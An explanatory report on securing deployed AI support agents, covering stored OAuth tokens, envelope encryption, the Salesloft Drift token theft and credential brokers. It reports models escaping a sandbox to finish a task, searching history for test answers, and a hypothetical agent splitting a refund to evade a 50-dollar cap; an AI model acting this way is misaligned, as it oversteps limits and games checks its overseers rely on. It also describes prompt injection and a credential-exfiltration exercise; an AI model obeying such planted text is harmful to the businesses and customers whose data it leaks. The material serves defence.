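# Security of deployed AI support agents: stored credentials, isolation, health monitoring and kill switches

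## What is an AI support agent, and what can go wrong with one?

An AI support agent is a language model that handles a company's customer requests and can act on them through connected systems, such as a mailbox, a helpdesk or a refund service. Unlike a simple chatbot, which only replies with text, an agent can also look up an order, change an address or send money back, so it needs the kind of access a company gives its own staff. Companies can rent the supporting software from a platform, which runs agents for many companies (its tenants) and connects each agent to its tenant's systems. Intercom, for instance, sells an agent named Fin that can cancel an order, check whether the customer qualifies for a refund and complete the refund.

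For example, an online shop might use one such agent to handle 100 messages an hour, day and night. The agent reads and sends mail from the support mailbox, looks up orders, and can refund up to 50 dollars without approval.

### One email, from arrival to log

A customer emails a shop to say that a mug arrived broken. Before the model receives the message, the support platform collects it from the shop's support mailbox using a credential, which is any secret that proves the right to use a system, such as a password, an API key or a token. The shop gave the platform this credential when it connected the mailbox.

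Next, the harness builds a prompt. The harness is the ordinary program that calls the model, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. The prompt contains the shop's instructions, the earlier messages in the thread, the text of the new email and a list of tools, which are the operations the agent can request. The model receives all of it as text.

The model replies with a request to look up the order. It cannot reach the order system itself and can only write a request in an agreed form, which the harness reads and routes. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of a hosted platform for general-purpose agents, describes a single form for every tool, which takes a name and an input and returns a string of text. To call the outside system, the platform needs a second credential, the one for the shop's order records. Intercom's own servers send such requests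 for Fin, with the token in the header. On Anthropic's platform, a separate proxy fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so the harness never handles the secret. A component that does this is called a credential broker.

Some tasks need more than a lookup. If a business customer attaches a spreadsheet of fifty orders, for example, the agent might write a short program to total them. That program runs in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code can reach. The broken mug case doesn't need a sandbox, and in Anthropic's design the platform creates one only when the model requests it.

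The platform adds the order details to the prompt. The model outputs a request for an 18-dollar refund, and the platform calls the payment service. The model then drafts an apology, which the platform sends from the support address. Even a routine email can take several exchanges between the model and the platform.

The harness writes an event to a log at each turn. Anthropic keeps that log outside the harness, so after a crash a new harness can read it and resume from the last event. Monitoring uses the same log, along with repeated automatic tests that check whether each component is running. The stop control should also be outside the loop. A platform can put it at the mailbox to keep new messages from reaching the model, at the harness to end the loop, or in front of the tools to block the model's requests.

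### Where failures come from

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, sorts the security risks of agents by whether they come from the user, the model or an outside attacker. Its evidence comes from a chat product, a coding agent and a desktop assistant, but the same categories apply to support agents with little adjustment.

A shop's staff and its customers both use its support agent. Staff configure the agent and can be careless. Intercom warns that testing a delete command on a live connection will delete the actual record. Customers write to the agent, and some lie about their purchases or who they are. Impersonation is easy by email because the sign-in check that Intercom recommends for its chat window doesn't apply to other channels. For those channels, Intercom tells businesses to use a one-time passcode or an equally secure method before exposing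 anyone's data.

The model can also do harm that nobody requested. Often this would be a simple error. Intercom lists as a risk that Fin could make up an identifier that happens to belong to another customer and retrieve that person's data. It rates the risk as low, though not zero, and advises tenants to check access rights on their own servers. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Its engineers argue that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around a restriction, often ones that nobody thought to forbid. At the shop, if a customer is owed 80 dollars and the refund limit is 50, the model might issue two refunds of 40.

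Outside attackers can go after the platform's software in the conventional way, or they can go through the material the agent reads.

Besides these three risks, agents are subject to ordinary software faults. In the first version of Anthropic's hosted platform, every part of an agent shared one container (a group of processes with its own view of files and network). Anthropic's engineers found that a bug in the harness, lost network packets and a dead container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, someone had to open a shell inside the container, but it often held user data too, so in practice the team could not debug it. A fault can also mislead a customer. If a connection to an outside system, such as a slow order database, times out during one of Fin's multi-step procedures, Fin does not retry. Intercom says that unless the tenant has written instructions for that case,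 Fin may stop unexpectedly or produce a response with no basis in the tenant's configuration.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When a user asks the agent to summarise the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes.

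The weakness comes from how the harness builds a prompt. The shop's instructions and the stranger's email reach the model as text in the same channel, and the model has to work out which parts to follow as instructions and which to treat only as information. Training makes the model better at this but does not turn the distinction into a rule that a program enforces.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied such attacks through a large public competition, and they list emails, documents and code repositories among the outside material that exposes agents to them. An office assistant reads mostly colleagues' messages, whereas a support agent's job is to read email from strangers all day. The shop cannot block unknown senders without shutting down customer support. Attackers can find the support address on the shop's website, and the agent's replies give them some idea of how each attempt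 went.

Where the harness puts the email may matter too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor on every injection test in the card. However, Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that resistance improved for web pages and tools but got worse for text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also lists pasted text in user messages among the behaviours that prompts and harnesses should address. A harness that puts each customer's email in the user's message, instead of returning it as a tool result, would seem to put a stranger's words where this model is weaker.

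### How often injection succeeds

In May 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker revises the text based on earlier results. The figures came from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public contests in attacking AI models.

By September, Anthropic had results for Fable 5.1 on a different Gray Swan test, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which grew out of work by Dziemian and colleagues. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen from contest entries because they worked across several models. Each attack is designed to cause something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time after one attempt,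 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The most resistant model from another developer had a rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%.

The average combines rates that differ by type of task. After fifteen attempts, the rate was 4.1% when Fable 5.1 operated a graphical screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. An agent that looks up orders through tools, like the shop's, most resembles the tool-use group, which had the lowest rate on this test.

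There are several reasons not to rely on that zero, one of which is that benchmarks go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gave a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but the September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two publications, the reported test set gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, so the two results are not strictly comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is why OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

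An automated attacker that learns succeeds far more often than a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against a strengthened version of Gray Swan's automated attacker, with 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 56.87% of the attempts succeeded. Probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them reduced this to 12.80%. The attacker had an advantage because it had trained on the same 40 scenarios. A real attacker would not know the target's set-up and would risk detection with every attempt. Anthropic's safety classifiers divert some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A shop that chose a model for its resistance to attack would therefore want to know which model is reading its mail.

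The newest figures, from November 2026, are less reassuring. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security vendor with an obvious interest in the subject, places its attacks inside long office tasks, such as the analysis of a bond portfolio. With five tries (k=5), the attack success rate was 2.4% against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. Across the 21 models in the original line-up, it was 34.9%. Fable 5.2's direct predecessor had a rate of 1.0% after fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's test. The newer model's tenfold higher rate probably reflects differences in the attacks and tasks more than differences between the models. Neither benchmark specifically tests support desks.

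Price also matters, because a platform that answers thousands of routine messages has good reason to use a small, cheap model. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it was less resistant than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use.

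### What a small rate means for the shop

If each attack has a 0.1% chance of success and a shop receives 100 messages an hour, one in a thousand of them hostile, the shop faces 2.4 attacks a day and can expect one to succeed about every fourteen months. If every message were an attack, which no real shop faces, one would succeed about every ten hours.

The milder calculation does not account for attackers choosing how often they write. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 on the Gray Swan benchmark rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts, and the shop normally receives fifteen emails every nine minutes. Attackers can also resend an email that works. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving the company's coding agent a prompt that told it, among routine steps, to send cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent complied in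 24 of 25 runs. That rate does not transfer to a stranger's email, because the instructions came from a trusted user, but it suggests how reliably a text can work once someone has found the right one.

An agent's blast radius is the most damage it could do with its access if it failed or were hijacked. The shop's 50-dollar limit caps the size of each refund but not the number of refunds. One full refund per message comes to 5,000 dollars an hour, and a hijacked agent could issue more than one per message. With access to the mailbox, it could also read whatever customers have written to the shop and email any of them from the shop's genuine address. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do, and observes that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage grows with every new capability and permission.

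Platforms use four practices to secure both components. Credential protection is meant to keep passwords, keys and tokens away from anyone or anything that could leak or misuse them, including the model. Isolation separates each agent's execution environment from other tenants and from networks the agent doesn't need to contact. Health monitoring should reveal when an agent has broken down or is doing harm. A kill switch stops the agent from acting, regardless of what the model does.

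## How do platforms store the credentials that agents need?

Before a support agent can read email, the shop has to give the platform a credential for the mailbox. Most mail services issue one through OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password. The platform keeps the resulting secrets for as long as the agent is in use, so that the agent can answer mail at any hour without someone signing in.

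### Connecting a mailbox

Suppose the shop uses Gmail. In the flow Google documents, a staff member clicks a button on the platform, which sends the browser to Google's sign-in page. The request includes the platform's client ID, which identifies its app, and the requested scopes, which are the operations the token will permit. The staff member signs in with Google, so the platform never receives the password. Google then lists the scopes and asks for consent.

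If the staff member agrees, Google sends the browser back to the platform with a one-time code. The platform's server exchanges this code for two tokens, using a client secret to prove its identity. The access token, which the platform sends with every request to Gmail, usually lasts an hour. The platform has to store the refresh token, which lasts much longer, and sends it to Google whenever it needs a new access token.

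A stolen refresh token gives access to one shop's mailbox, whereas the client secret belongs to the platform and serves all its tenants. Google's *OAuth 2.0 Policies* warn that anyone holding an app's client credentials can use its identity to access user information. Google recommends storing these credentials in a secret manager and forbids developers to put them in public code repositories.

Not every system offers OAuth. For a small order database, someone at the shop might create an API key in the database's settings and paste it into the platform. Many such keys never expire, and some allow everything the account can do. Copies also tend to remain in the email or chat message a colleague used to share the key. If the platform leaks the key, it has to rely on someone with access to the order database to cancel it.

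### Choosing the scopes

Google lists fourteen scopes for Gmail and sorts them by sensitivity. Sending email is "sensitive", while reading the whole mailbox, or even just its labels and headers, is "restricted", the strictest class. An agent that answers customers has to read and send email, so the platform could request only those two permissions. It could also request a broader scope that covers both and lets it modify the mailbox, or the broadest, which adds permanent deletion. Google requires the broadest scope for any use of the older mail protocols IMAP, SMTP and POP3, so a platform that connects over IMAP holds a token that could permanently delete the shop's mail, though the agent never needs to do that.

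None of the fourteen scopes restricts an app to certain senders or dates. An agent with a token that lets it read the complaint about the broken mug can also read messages the shop's lawyer sends to the same address. Giving the agent its own mailbox may help the shop more than any choice of scope.

### What Google and Microsoft demand of apps that read mail

Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires a developer who wants a restricted scope to explain why a narrower one would not be enough and to supply a video of the app using the data. If the app can reach that data from or through a server, as any hosted support platform does, it must also pass a security assessment by a Google-approved independent assessor at least every 12 months. Google's *Security Assessment* describes two levels, AL1 and AL2, which depend on the number of users, the scopes and other signs of risk. An app that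 has passed at AL2 stays at AL2 in later years. A shop that builds an agent only for its own staff accounts is exempt from these requirements.

Microsoft relies more on the customer. In October 2025, its *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced that an administrator would have to approve third-party apps that access mail, whether through Microsoft Graph, its modern interface, or through older protocols such as IMAP. The rule applies to organisations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings, which is the default for new organisations. Popular mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird are exempt. Apps that users had already approved kept their access, even if the users had forgotten about them. A later notice (Microsoft, 2026) extended the requirement to more permissions for Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, from June 2026.

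Microsoft runs an audit programme that includes yearly penetration tests. It recommends the programme for apps that use Graph but requires it only in some cases. The lighter option is a self-assessment that most developers can finish in an hour or less.

At a large company, requiring the administrator's approval means someone with security training may look at the request. In a five-person shop, the administrator is probably the person who wanted the agent, so the approval adds no independent review. Google's annual assessment protects that shop better, but the system may change every week between assessments.

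### Encryption at rest

Google requires developers to encrypt users' tokens at rest, meaning in storage. How well this protects the tokens depends heavily on where the encryption happens. With disk encryption, the storage system encrypts data as it writes and decrypts it as it reads. This protects the tokens if someone steals the disk, but anyone who can query the running database can read them. With application-level encryption, the platform's software encrypts each token before sending it to the database, so a query returns only ciphertext.

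If the platform stores the encryption key in the same database as the tokens, anyone who steals the database gets both. Envelope encryption avoids this with two keys. A data key encrypts the token, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays inside a key-management service, a separate system that uses keys on request without releasing them.

To store the shop's refresh token T, the platform goes through these steps:

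1. The platform asks the key-management service for a new data key. The service generates a random key K and returns it in two forms: K itself, and W = E(M, K), which is K encrypted under the master key M.
2. The platform encrypts the token with the data key, giving C = E(K, T).
3. It writes C and W to the database and erases K and T from memory.

An hour later the access token has expired and the agent needs another:

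1. The platform reads C and W from the database and sends W to the key-management service.
2. The service checks that the caller has permission, logs the request, decrypts W with M and returns K.
3. The platform decrypts C with K to recover T, sends T to Google for a new access token, and erases K and T again.

The second layer also reduces the work of replacing the master key, because the platform re-encrypts only each W, which is a few dozen bytes long, and leaves every C unchanged. Even after the platform replaces the key, a token that has already leaked stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it.

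### Four thefts

If a thief copies the database, perhaps through a flaw that lets an outsider run queries, the copy contains C and W for every tenant, but both are useless without M. The thief can't guess a data key either, because a modern one has 256 bits. Envelope encryption therefore protects the credentials from this kind of theft, which disk encryption alone would not do.

Someone who steals a backup can't decrypt the tokens in it unless the platform also backed up the server's login for the key-management service. Backups may still contain tokens that the platform has since deleted from the live database. Google tells developers to revoke a token they no longer need before deleting it. Any copy left in a backup is then useless, even if someone decrypts it.

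Encrypting stored tokens offers much less protection if an intruder compromises an application server. The server must be able to decrypt tokens for the agent to work, and the key-management service cannot distinguish the intruder's requests from legitimate ones, so the intruder can decrypt one token after another. The service still records each request, and the platform can cap how many a server may make per minute, but the record helps only if somebody monitors it, and the cap only if somebody has set it. Platforms can also allow fewer servers to decrypt tokens, for example by limiting that permission to a credential broker that the agent cannot enter.

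What a malicious insider can do depends on their job. A database administrator with no rights in the key-management service is in the same position as the thief who copied the database. An engineer who can put new code on the application server, or grant permissions in the key-management service, can do whatever the intruder on the server could. The platform can require a second person to approve such changes.

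### Making a stolen credential worth less

Since encryption doesn't stop an intruder who can decrypt, platforms also try to limit what a successful theft yields.

A platform can give each shop its own master key and allow the process that works for a shop to use only that shop's key. An intruder in that process then gets only that shop's tokens. This protection depends on the permissions, because if a single server identity may use every shop's key, an intruder on that server gets every shop's tokens, just as with one shared key. Even then, separate keys let the platform destroy a shop's key when it leaves, which makes its tokens unreadable in every old backup at once.

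Rotation means replacing a credential and cancelling the old one, so that a stolen copy stops working. Microsoft issues a new refresh token each time an app uses one, but this is not full rotation because it does not revoke the old token. A server app's refresh token lasts 90 days by default, so a stolen copy can keep working for most of that time after the platform has replaced it. Microsoft asks developers to delete each old token securely.

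Short token lifetimes limit the damage from theft without anyone having to act. A Google access token copied from a log is useless within about an hour, but a thief with the refresh token can keep making new ones. Google's refresh tokens lapse after six months without use, according to Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026), but a support agent uses its token every day. Nylas, which connects other firms' software to mailboxes, tells customers that Google's refresh tokens for production apps typically do not expire. Nylas's own access tokens have no set expiry, though Nylas cancels them when the credentials behind them become invalid. A support platform that reaches mail through such an intermediary may therefore replace Google's one-hour token with one that has no set expiry.

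A shop that suspects a theft can revoke an agent's access to Gmail by changing the mailbox password. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* confirms that a new password invalidates both access and refresh tokens. With Microsoft, a refresh token issued to an app on a server still works after the user changes the password, and an administrator's reset revokes it only if done from certain Microsoft admin pages.

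A narrow scope limits which operations a thief can perform with a stolen token, but usually not how much they can do with the operations it allows. If the token can only look up orders, the thief cannot issue refunds with it but can look up every order the shop has ever taken.

### What Intercom documents

Intercom stores the tokens for Fin's connections to outside systems in the header configuration, the settings sent at the top of each request. It encrypts these values at rest, along with the request's address and body. Its help page does not specify whether each tenant has a separate key or which of Intercom's servers are allowed to decrypt the data. A shop could conclude from the page that a stolen disk would be harmless, but could not conclude the same about a stolen database export.

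Intercom's administrator guide *Setting up Data connectors authentication* (Forbes) describes ready-made OAuth connections for services such as Salesforce and HubSpot. Administrators can see which scopes the token has. For other systems, they can paste in a static token, which Intercom sends unchanged with every request.

The administrator can also set up a token that Intercom renews. When the shop's server rejects a request with an error code such as 401, Intercom fetches a new token and retries once. Intercom therefore has to store whatever it needs to fetch the token, such as a client ID and client secret. That secret may remain valid for years, even though each token may expire within minutes.

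Static tokens, and some renewable ones, cannot vary by customer, so the same credential must give access to the records of everyone who writes to the shop. Intercom also offers user tokens, which the shop's own systems create for each customer and pass along through the shop's website or app. The order system can then block access to other customers' data, whatever Fin requests. Email does not come through the website or app, so the mug customer's emailed request would presumably use the shared credential.

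### The Salesloft Drift theft

The best-documented theft of stored tokens from a chat-agent company took place in August 2025. The company, Salesloft, owns Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites, mainly to talk to potential buyers. Salesloft stored OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales records and support cases. The thieves targeted the stored tokens directly and didn't have to trick the model.

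Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the company's account, based on an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. From March to June 2025 an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code. The intruder downloaded code from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. According to Mandiant's summary, the intruder also used Salesloft's GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, and took secrets held in environment variables, the settings that a program reads when it starts. The intruder then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services and obtained the customers' OAuth tokens.

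CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or the Amazon environment. The secrets from the environment variables would be an obvious way into the Amazon environment, but Salesloft's account doesn't say the intruder used them for that.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of what followed. From 8 August to at least 18 August, the group Google calls UNC6395 used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. It counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then retrieved them. Afterwards it searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as Amazon access keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage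 service. It deleted its export jobs to hide the activity, but Salesforce's logs survived.

On 9 August the group used tokens from Drift Email, another Drift product, to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The group could access only mailboxes connected to Drift.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published an unusually detailed timeline of its own case. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent several days learning how the data was organised and how many requests Salesforce would allow. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. When Cloudflare searched the same text, it found 104 Cloudflare API tokens that customers had pasted into their support requests. Cloudflare replaced all of them and found no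 sign that anyone had misused them.

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Cloudflare learned three days later that it was a victim. Salesloft first told customers without a Salesforce connection that they were safe. On 28 August, however, Google confirmed the mailbox thefts, revoked the Drift Email tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and began restoring it on 16 September.

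The number of victims is uncertain. A Google analyst told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". By September, The Hacker News (2025) had counted 22 companies that confirmed they were affected. That count is surely too low, because companies have little reason to volunteer such news, but the 700 includes organisations that may have lost nothing.

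### Which measures would have helped

The theft began with secrets that were too easy to find. After the break-in, Mandiant and Salesloft replaced the secrets they found in code, added tools to keep new ones out, and stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub. If Salesloft had kept its secrets in a dedicated secrets manager from the start, a copy of the code might not have led to customers' tokens.

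The role of encryption is harder to judge because neither Salesloft nor Google has said in these accounts whether or how Drift encrypted its tokens. Envelope encryption would have kept an intruder who only copied a database from reading the tokens. If the intruder had taken over a server or an identity with permission to decrypt, encryption would have done little beyond producing log entries.

Separate permissions for each tenant would probably have made the largest difference. Another Google analyst told CyberScoop that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the group access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. If no single credential had given that access, the group would have had to repeat the theft for every customer.

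Cloudflare now replaces the secrets of its Salesforce connections every week, but whether this would have helped depends on timing. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's account about four and a half days before copying the cases, so a weekly replacement on a random day would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling in between. An intruder who expected the replacement could have copied the cases within minutes of logging in, and one who still had access to Drift's storage could have taken the new secret. Rotating Salesloft's internal secrets might have worked better, if the intruder used the ones stolen in spring to enter the Amazon environment in summer.

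The clean-up depended on the type of credential. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens itself by changing its centrally managed client keys. For connections that used a pasted API key, it had to ask each customer to revoke the key in the other company's software.

Some of the most useful measures lay outside Drift's storage, such as limiting the IP addresses from which a customer's Salesforce account would accept Drift's token. Legitimate Drift traffic came from a published list of addresses, while the thieves connected from rented servers and the Tor anonymity network. Accepting the token only from the listed addresses would have blocked them, unless they had routed their requests through Drift's own machines. Intercom publishes the addresses that Fin's requests come from, so a shop can set up the same restriction on its order system.

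Narrower scopes might also have protected the support cases, since a chatbot that greets website visitors has little obvious need to read a company's whole case history. Support agents often do need past cases, so the remaining option is to keep secrets out of them. Intercom can mask card numbers in conversations, and it points customers to a separate app that can also redact API keys. Customers had sent the 104 tokens found in Cloudflare's cases in ordinary support messages, where no vault or key-management service would have protected them.

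## How can an agent use a credential without holding it?

Encryption protects a stored credential, but when the agent looks up an order, some program has to hold the decrypted credential at least briefly. If the agent can read that program's files or settings, anyone who can steer the agent may be able to get the credential.

### How an agent leaks what it can read

If someone at the shop writes the order system's API key into the agent's instructions, the harness includes the key in every prompt, and the model could repeat it to a customer as easily as it repeats the returns policy. Telling the model to keep the key secret makes a leak less likely, but no program enforces that instruction.

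A key in an environment variable or a file is harder to reach, and an agent that can only call an order-lookup tool cannot read either. But an agent that can run code, for example to total a spreadsheet, can write a program that prints every environment variable and reads every file in the sandbox. The harness then returns the output to the model as text. In 2026, the firm Pluto Security examined Anthropic's hosted agent platform from inside the sandbox and confirmed that the agent could read environment variables, mounted files and its standing instructions.

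In the first version of that platform, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment, and could then use the stolen tokens to start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic's engineers responded by moving the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. Anthropic calls narrowing the tokens' scope an obvious remedy, but the engineers did not want to rely on guesses about what an increasingly capable model could do with a limited token.

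Keys can also leak without an attacker. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a coding agent that opens a project's settings file to look up a key's name. This puts the live key in the model's context, and the agent may then copy it into a test file or publish it with the code. A support agent that read a key this way could copy it into a ticket.

### The February 2026 exercise

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, Claude stole cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The theft depended on the ability of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read files on the user's machine. A researcher emailed an employee a ready-to-paste prompt in what looked like a colleague's request for help, and the employee gave it to Claude Code. One step in the prompt told the agent to read the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials and encode the contents before sending them out.

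The defences inside the model didn't prevent the theft. According to Anthropic, they depend on what the user appears to want, and because the user had supplied the instruction, a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. The company's engineers concluded that only controls in the environment could have stopped it, either by keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the upload.

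An employee at the shop could paste helpful-looking instructions from a stranger into the support agent's configuration, and the model would be unlikely to reject them. Red Hat, which sells a platform for running agents, reports that in automated attacks on one agent, sandboxing alone reduced the success rate of credential theft from 67% to zero.

### One request through a credential broker

A credential broker lets an agent use a key it can't read. Suppose the agent has to look up order 48213, and the shop's order system accepts only a static API key. The platform gives the real key to the broker. The agent's environment gets a placeholder, a meaningless string that stands in for the key, and a session token that identifies the agent to the broker.

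| Part of the request | As it leaves the agent | As it reaches the order system |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Look up order 48213 | Look up order 48213 |
| Key in the header | Placeholder | Real API key |
| Proof of identity for the broker | Session token | None |

Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* traces a similar request through Agent Vault, the company's open-source broker. Applied to the shop, the steps are:

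1. A program working for the agent builds the request, with the placeholder where the key belongs, and sends it to the broker.
2. The broker checks the session token to establish which agent is calling and which credentials it may use.
3. The broker checks the request against its policy. In Agent Vault, a policy can limit a credential to one host, to certain methods (such as reading but not deleting) and to certain parts of the service.
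4. The broker decrypts the real key, puts it in place of the placeholder and forwards the request.
5. The order system returns the order, as it would for any customer of its API, and the broker passes the response to the agent.

If a hijacked agent emails the placeholder to an attacker, no outside service will accept it. The session token is more useful to an attacker, because anyone who holds it and can reach the broker can send requests until it expires. Infisical therefore advises keeping the broker off the public internet. Agent Vault's sessions can last 30 minutes, a week or indefinitely. Infisical says a revocation reaches running agents within 60 seconds by default.

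Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts a request from the sender to the destination, so a proxy in between can't read the placeholder or replace it with the real credential. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes two solutions. The agent can call a tool that runs outside its environment and makes the authenticated request itself. Or the platform can install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment, so that the proxy can decrypt each request, edit it and encrypt it again. Some programs ignore proxy settings and connect directly, so the platform also has to redirect or block their traffic at the network level.

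Many support agents need only the tool, without a separate broker. Intercom's servers already do a broker's job for Fin by adding the token, so the model doesn't need to see it. A separate broker matters more when the agent can run its own code, or when the platform wants fewer of its servers to be able to decrypt tokens.

### Who sees the secret

Some platforms use the credential before the agent starts. When Anthropic's platform prepares a sandbox for work on a code repository, it uses the repository's access token to copy the code and set up Git, the standard version-control program. The agent can then fetch and submit code through Git without handling the token. The set-up program sees the token, and the Git connection must be able to use it afterwards. Anthropic says the token is unreachable from the sandbox but does not explain how it is kept hidden from the agent while Git uses it.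 This matters because a common way to set up Git leaves the token in a plain text file.

For most other tools, Anthropic uses its vault and proxy, both outside the sandbox. Each request reaches the proxy with a token tied to the session, and the proxy uses that token to find the matching credential. Only the vault, the proxy and the outside service handle the credential.

Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes a setup in which the developer creates a vault for each end user and specifies it when starting a session. The platform uses the tool server's address to choose the credential, so the agent doesn't select one. Anthropic's interface accepts secrets but never returns them, and Pluto Security found that the agent could not list a vault's contents.

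The weak point is the developer's own API key. An earlier version of the guide warned that anyone with a key for a workspace, Anthropic's unit for grouping a developer's resources, can use the vaults in it. If a support platform kept all its tenants in one workspace, a thief with the workspace key could start sessions that used any tenant's tokens, though the thief couldn't read the tokens themselves. The tenants would all depend on a single credential, much as Drift's customers did.

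Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud systems, keeps credentials in a separate identity component. The agent's tools run in a small virtual machine, apart from its reasoning. Each tool call starts a new process, and the identity component issues a short-lived token for that call. Microsoft gives two descriptions of how the token is then used. In one, the tool process receives the token and makes the call. In the other, a network proxy attaches the token, and the tool's code never handles it. The tool process may be running code that the agent has just written. If the process receives the token, hijacked code could read it, though a thief could do little with a token that works only once.

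Placeholder replacement suits agents that use ordinary command-line programs, which read a key from an environment variable. Agent Vault uses this method, and *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced it for keys in Anthropic's vaults. The broker and the destination receive the real key, while the model, the sandbox and the program that sends the request have only the placeholder. A platform can also change the key in the vault without restarting the agent.

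Platforms have different rules for when to replace a placeholder. NVIDIA's *Providers*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent runtime OpenShell, describes two checks. The network policy must allow the program to contact the destination, and the credential must be bound to that destination. If a hijacked agent sends the order key's placeholder to another permitted site, OpenShell rejects the request and records a security finding. Anthropic's platform forwards the request with the placeholder still in it. Neither response reveals the key, but a security finding alerts the platform to a problem.

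The method fails with programs that never send the key. Some services, including Amazon's, require a signature computed with the key, and a signature computed with a placeholder is invalid. OpenShell's proxy can re-sign Amazon requests with the real key. Anthropic lists this type of program as unsupported.

Auth0, an identity company, uses delegated token exchange, in which a program trades one token for another suited to a particular task. When a user connects a Google account, Auth0 stores Google's refresh token in its Token Vault. The developer's application exchanges an Auth0 token for a Google access token when the agent needs one. The refresh token stays with Auth0, but the tool's code receives the access token.

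In Auth0's sample code, a developer's function uses the access token to read a calendar and returns only the events to the model. This keeps the token from the model as long as the agent can't run its own code in the same environment. If it could, it might also find the Auth0 token and exchange it for more access tokens.

### A proposed standard

Hartman (2026) tried to turn these practices into a common design in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*. Hartman, of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, submitted it in March 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. It was an individual draft, without the backing of a working group. It expired on 30 September 2026 under the IETF's six-month limit for drafts, and no second version appears to have followed.

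Other proposals are still current. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (Sweeney, 2026) combines existing standards to keep OAuth tokens away from agents. The draft expires on 29 January 2027. *AI-Auth* (2026), which expires on 7 January, says that many efforts in this field develop solutions in isolation. A shop therefore can't yet ask whether a platform complies with an established standard for credential brokers.

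Hartman's main idea is to split the broker into a policy decision point, which grants or denies requests without ever handling a credential, and a credential delivery point, which handles credentials but makes no policy decisions.

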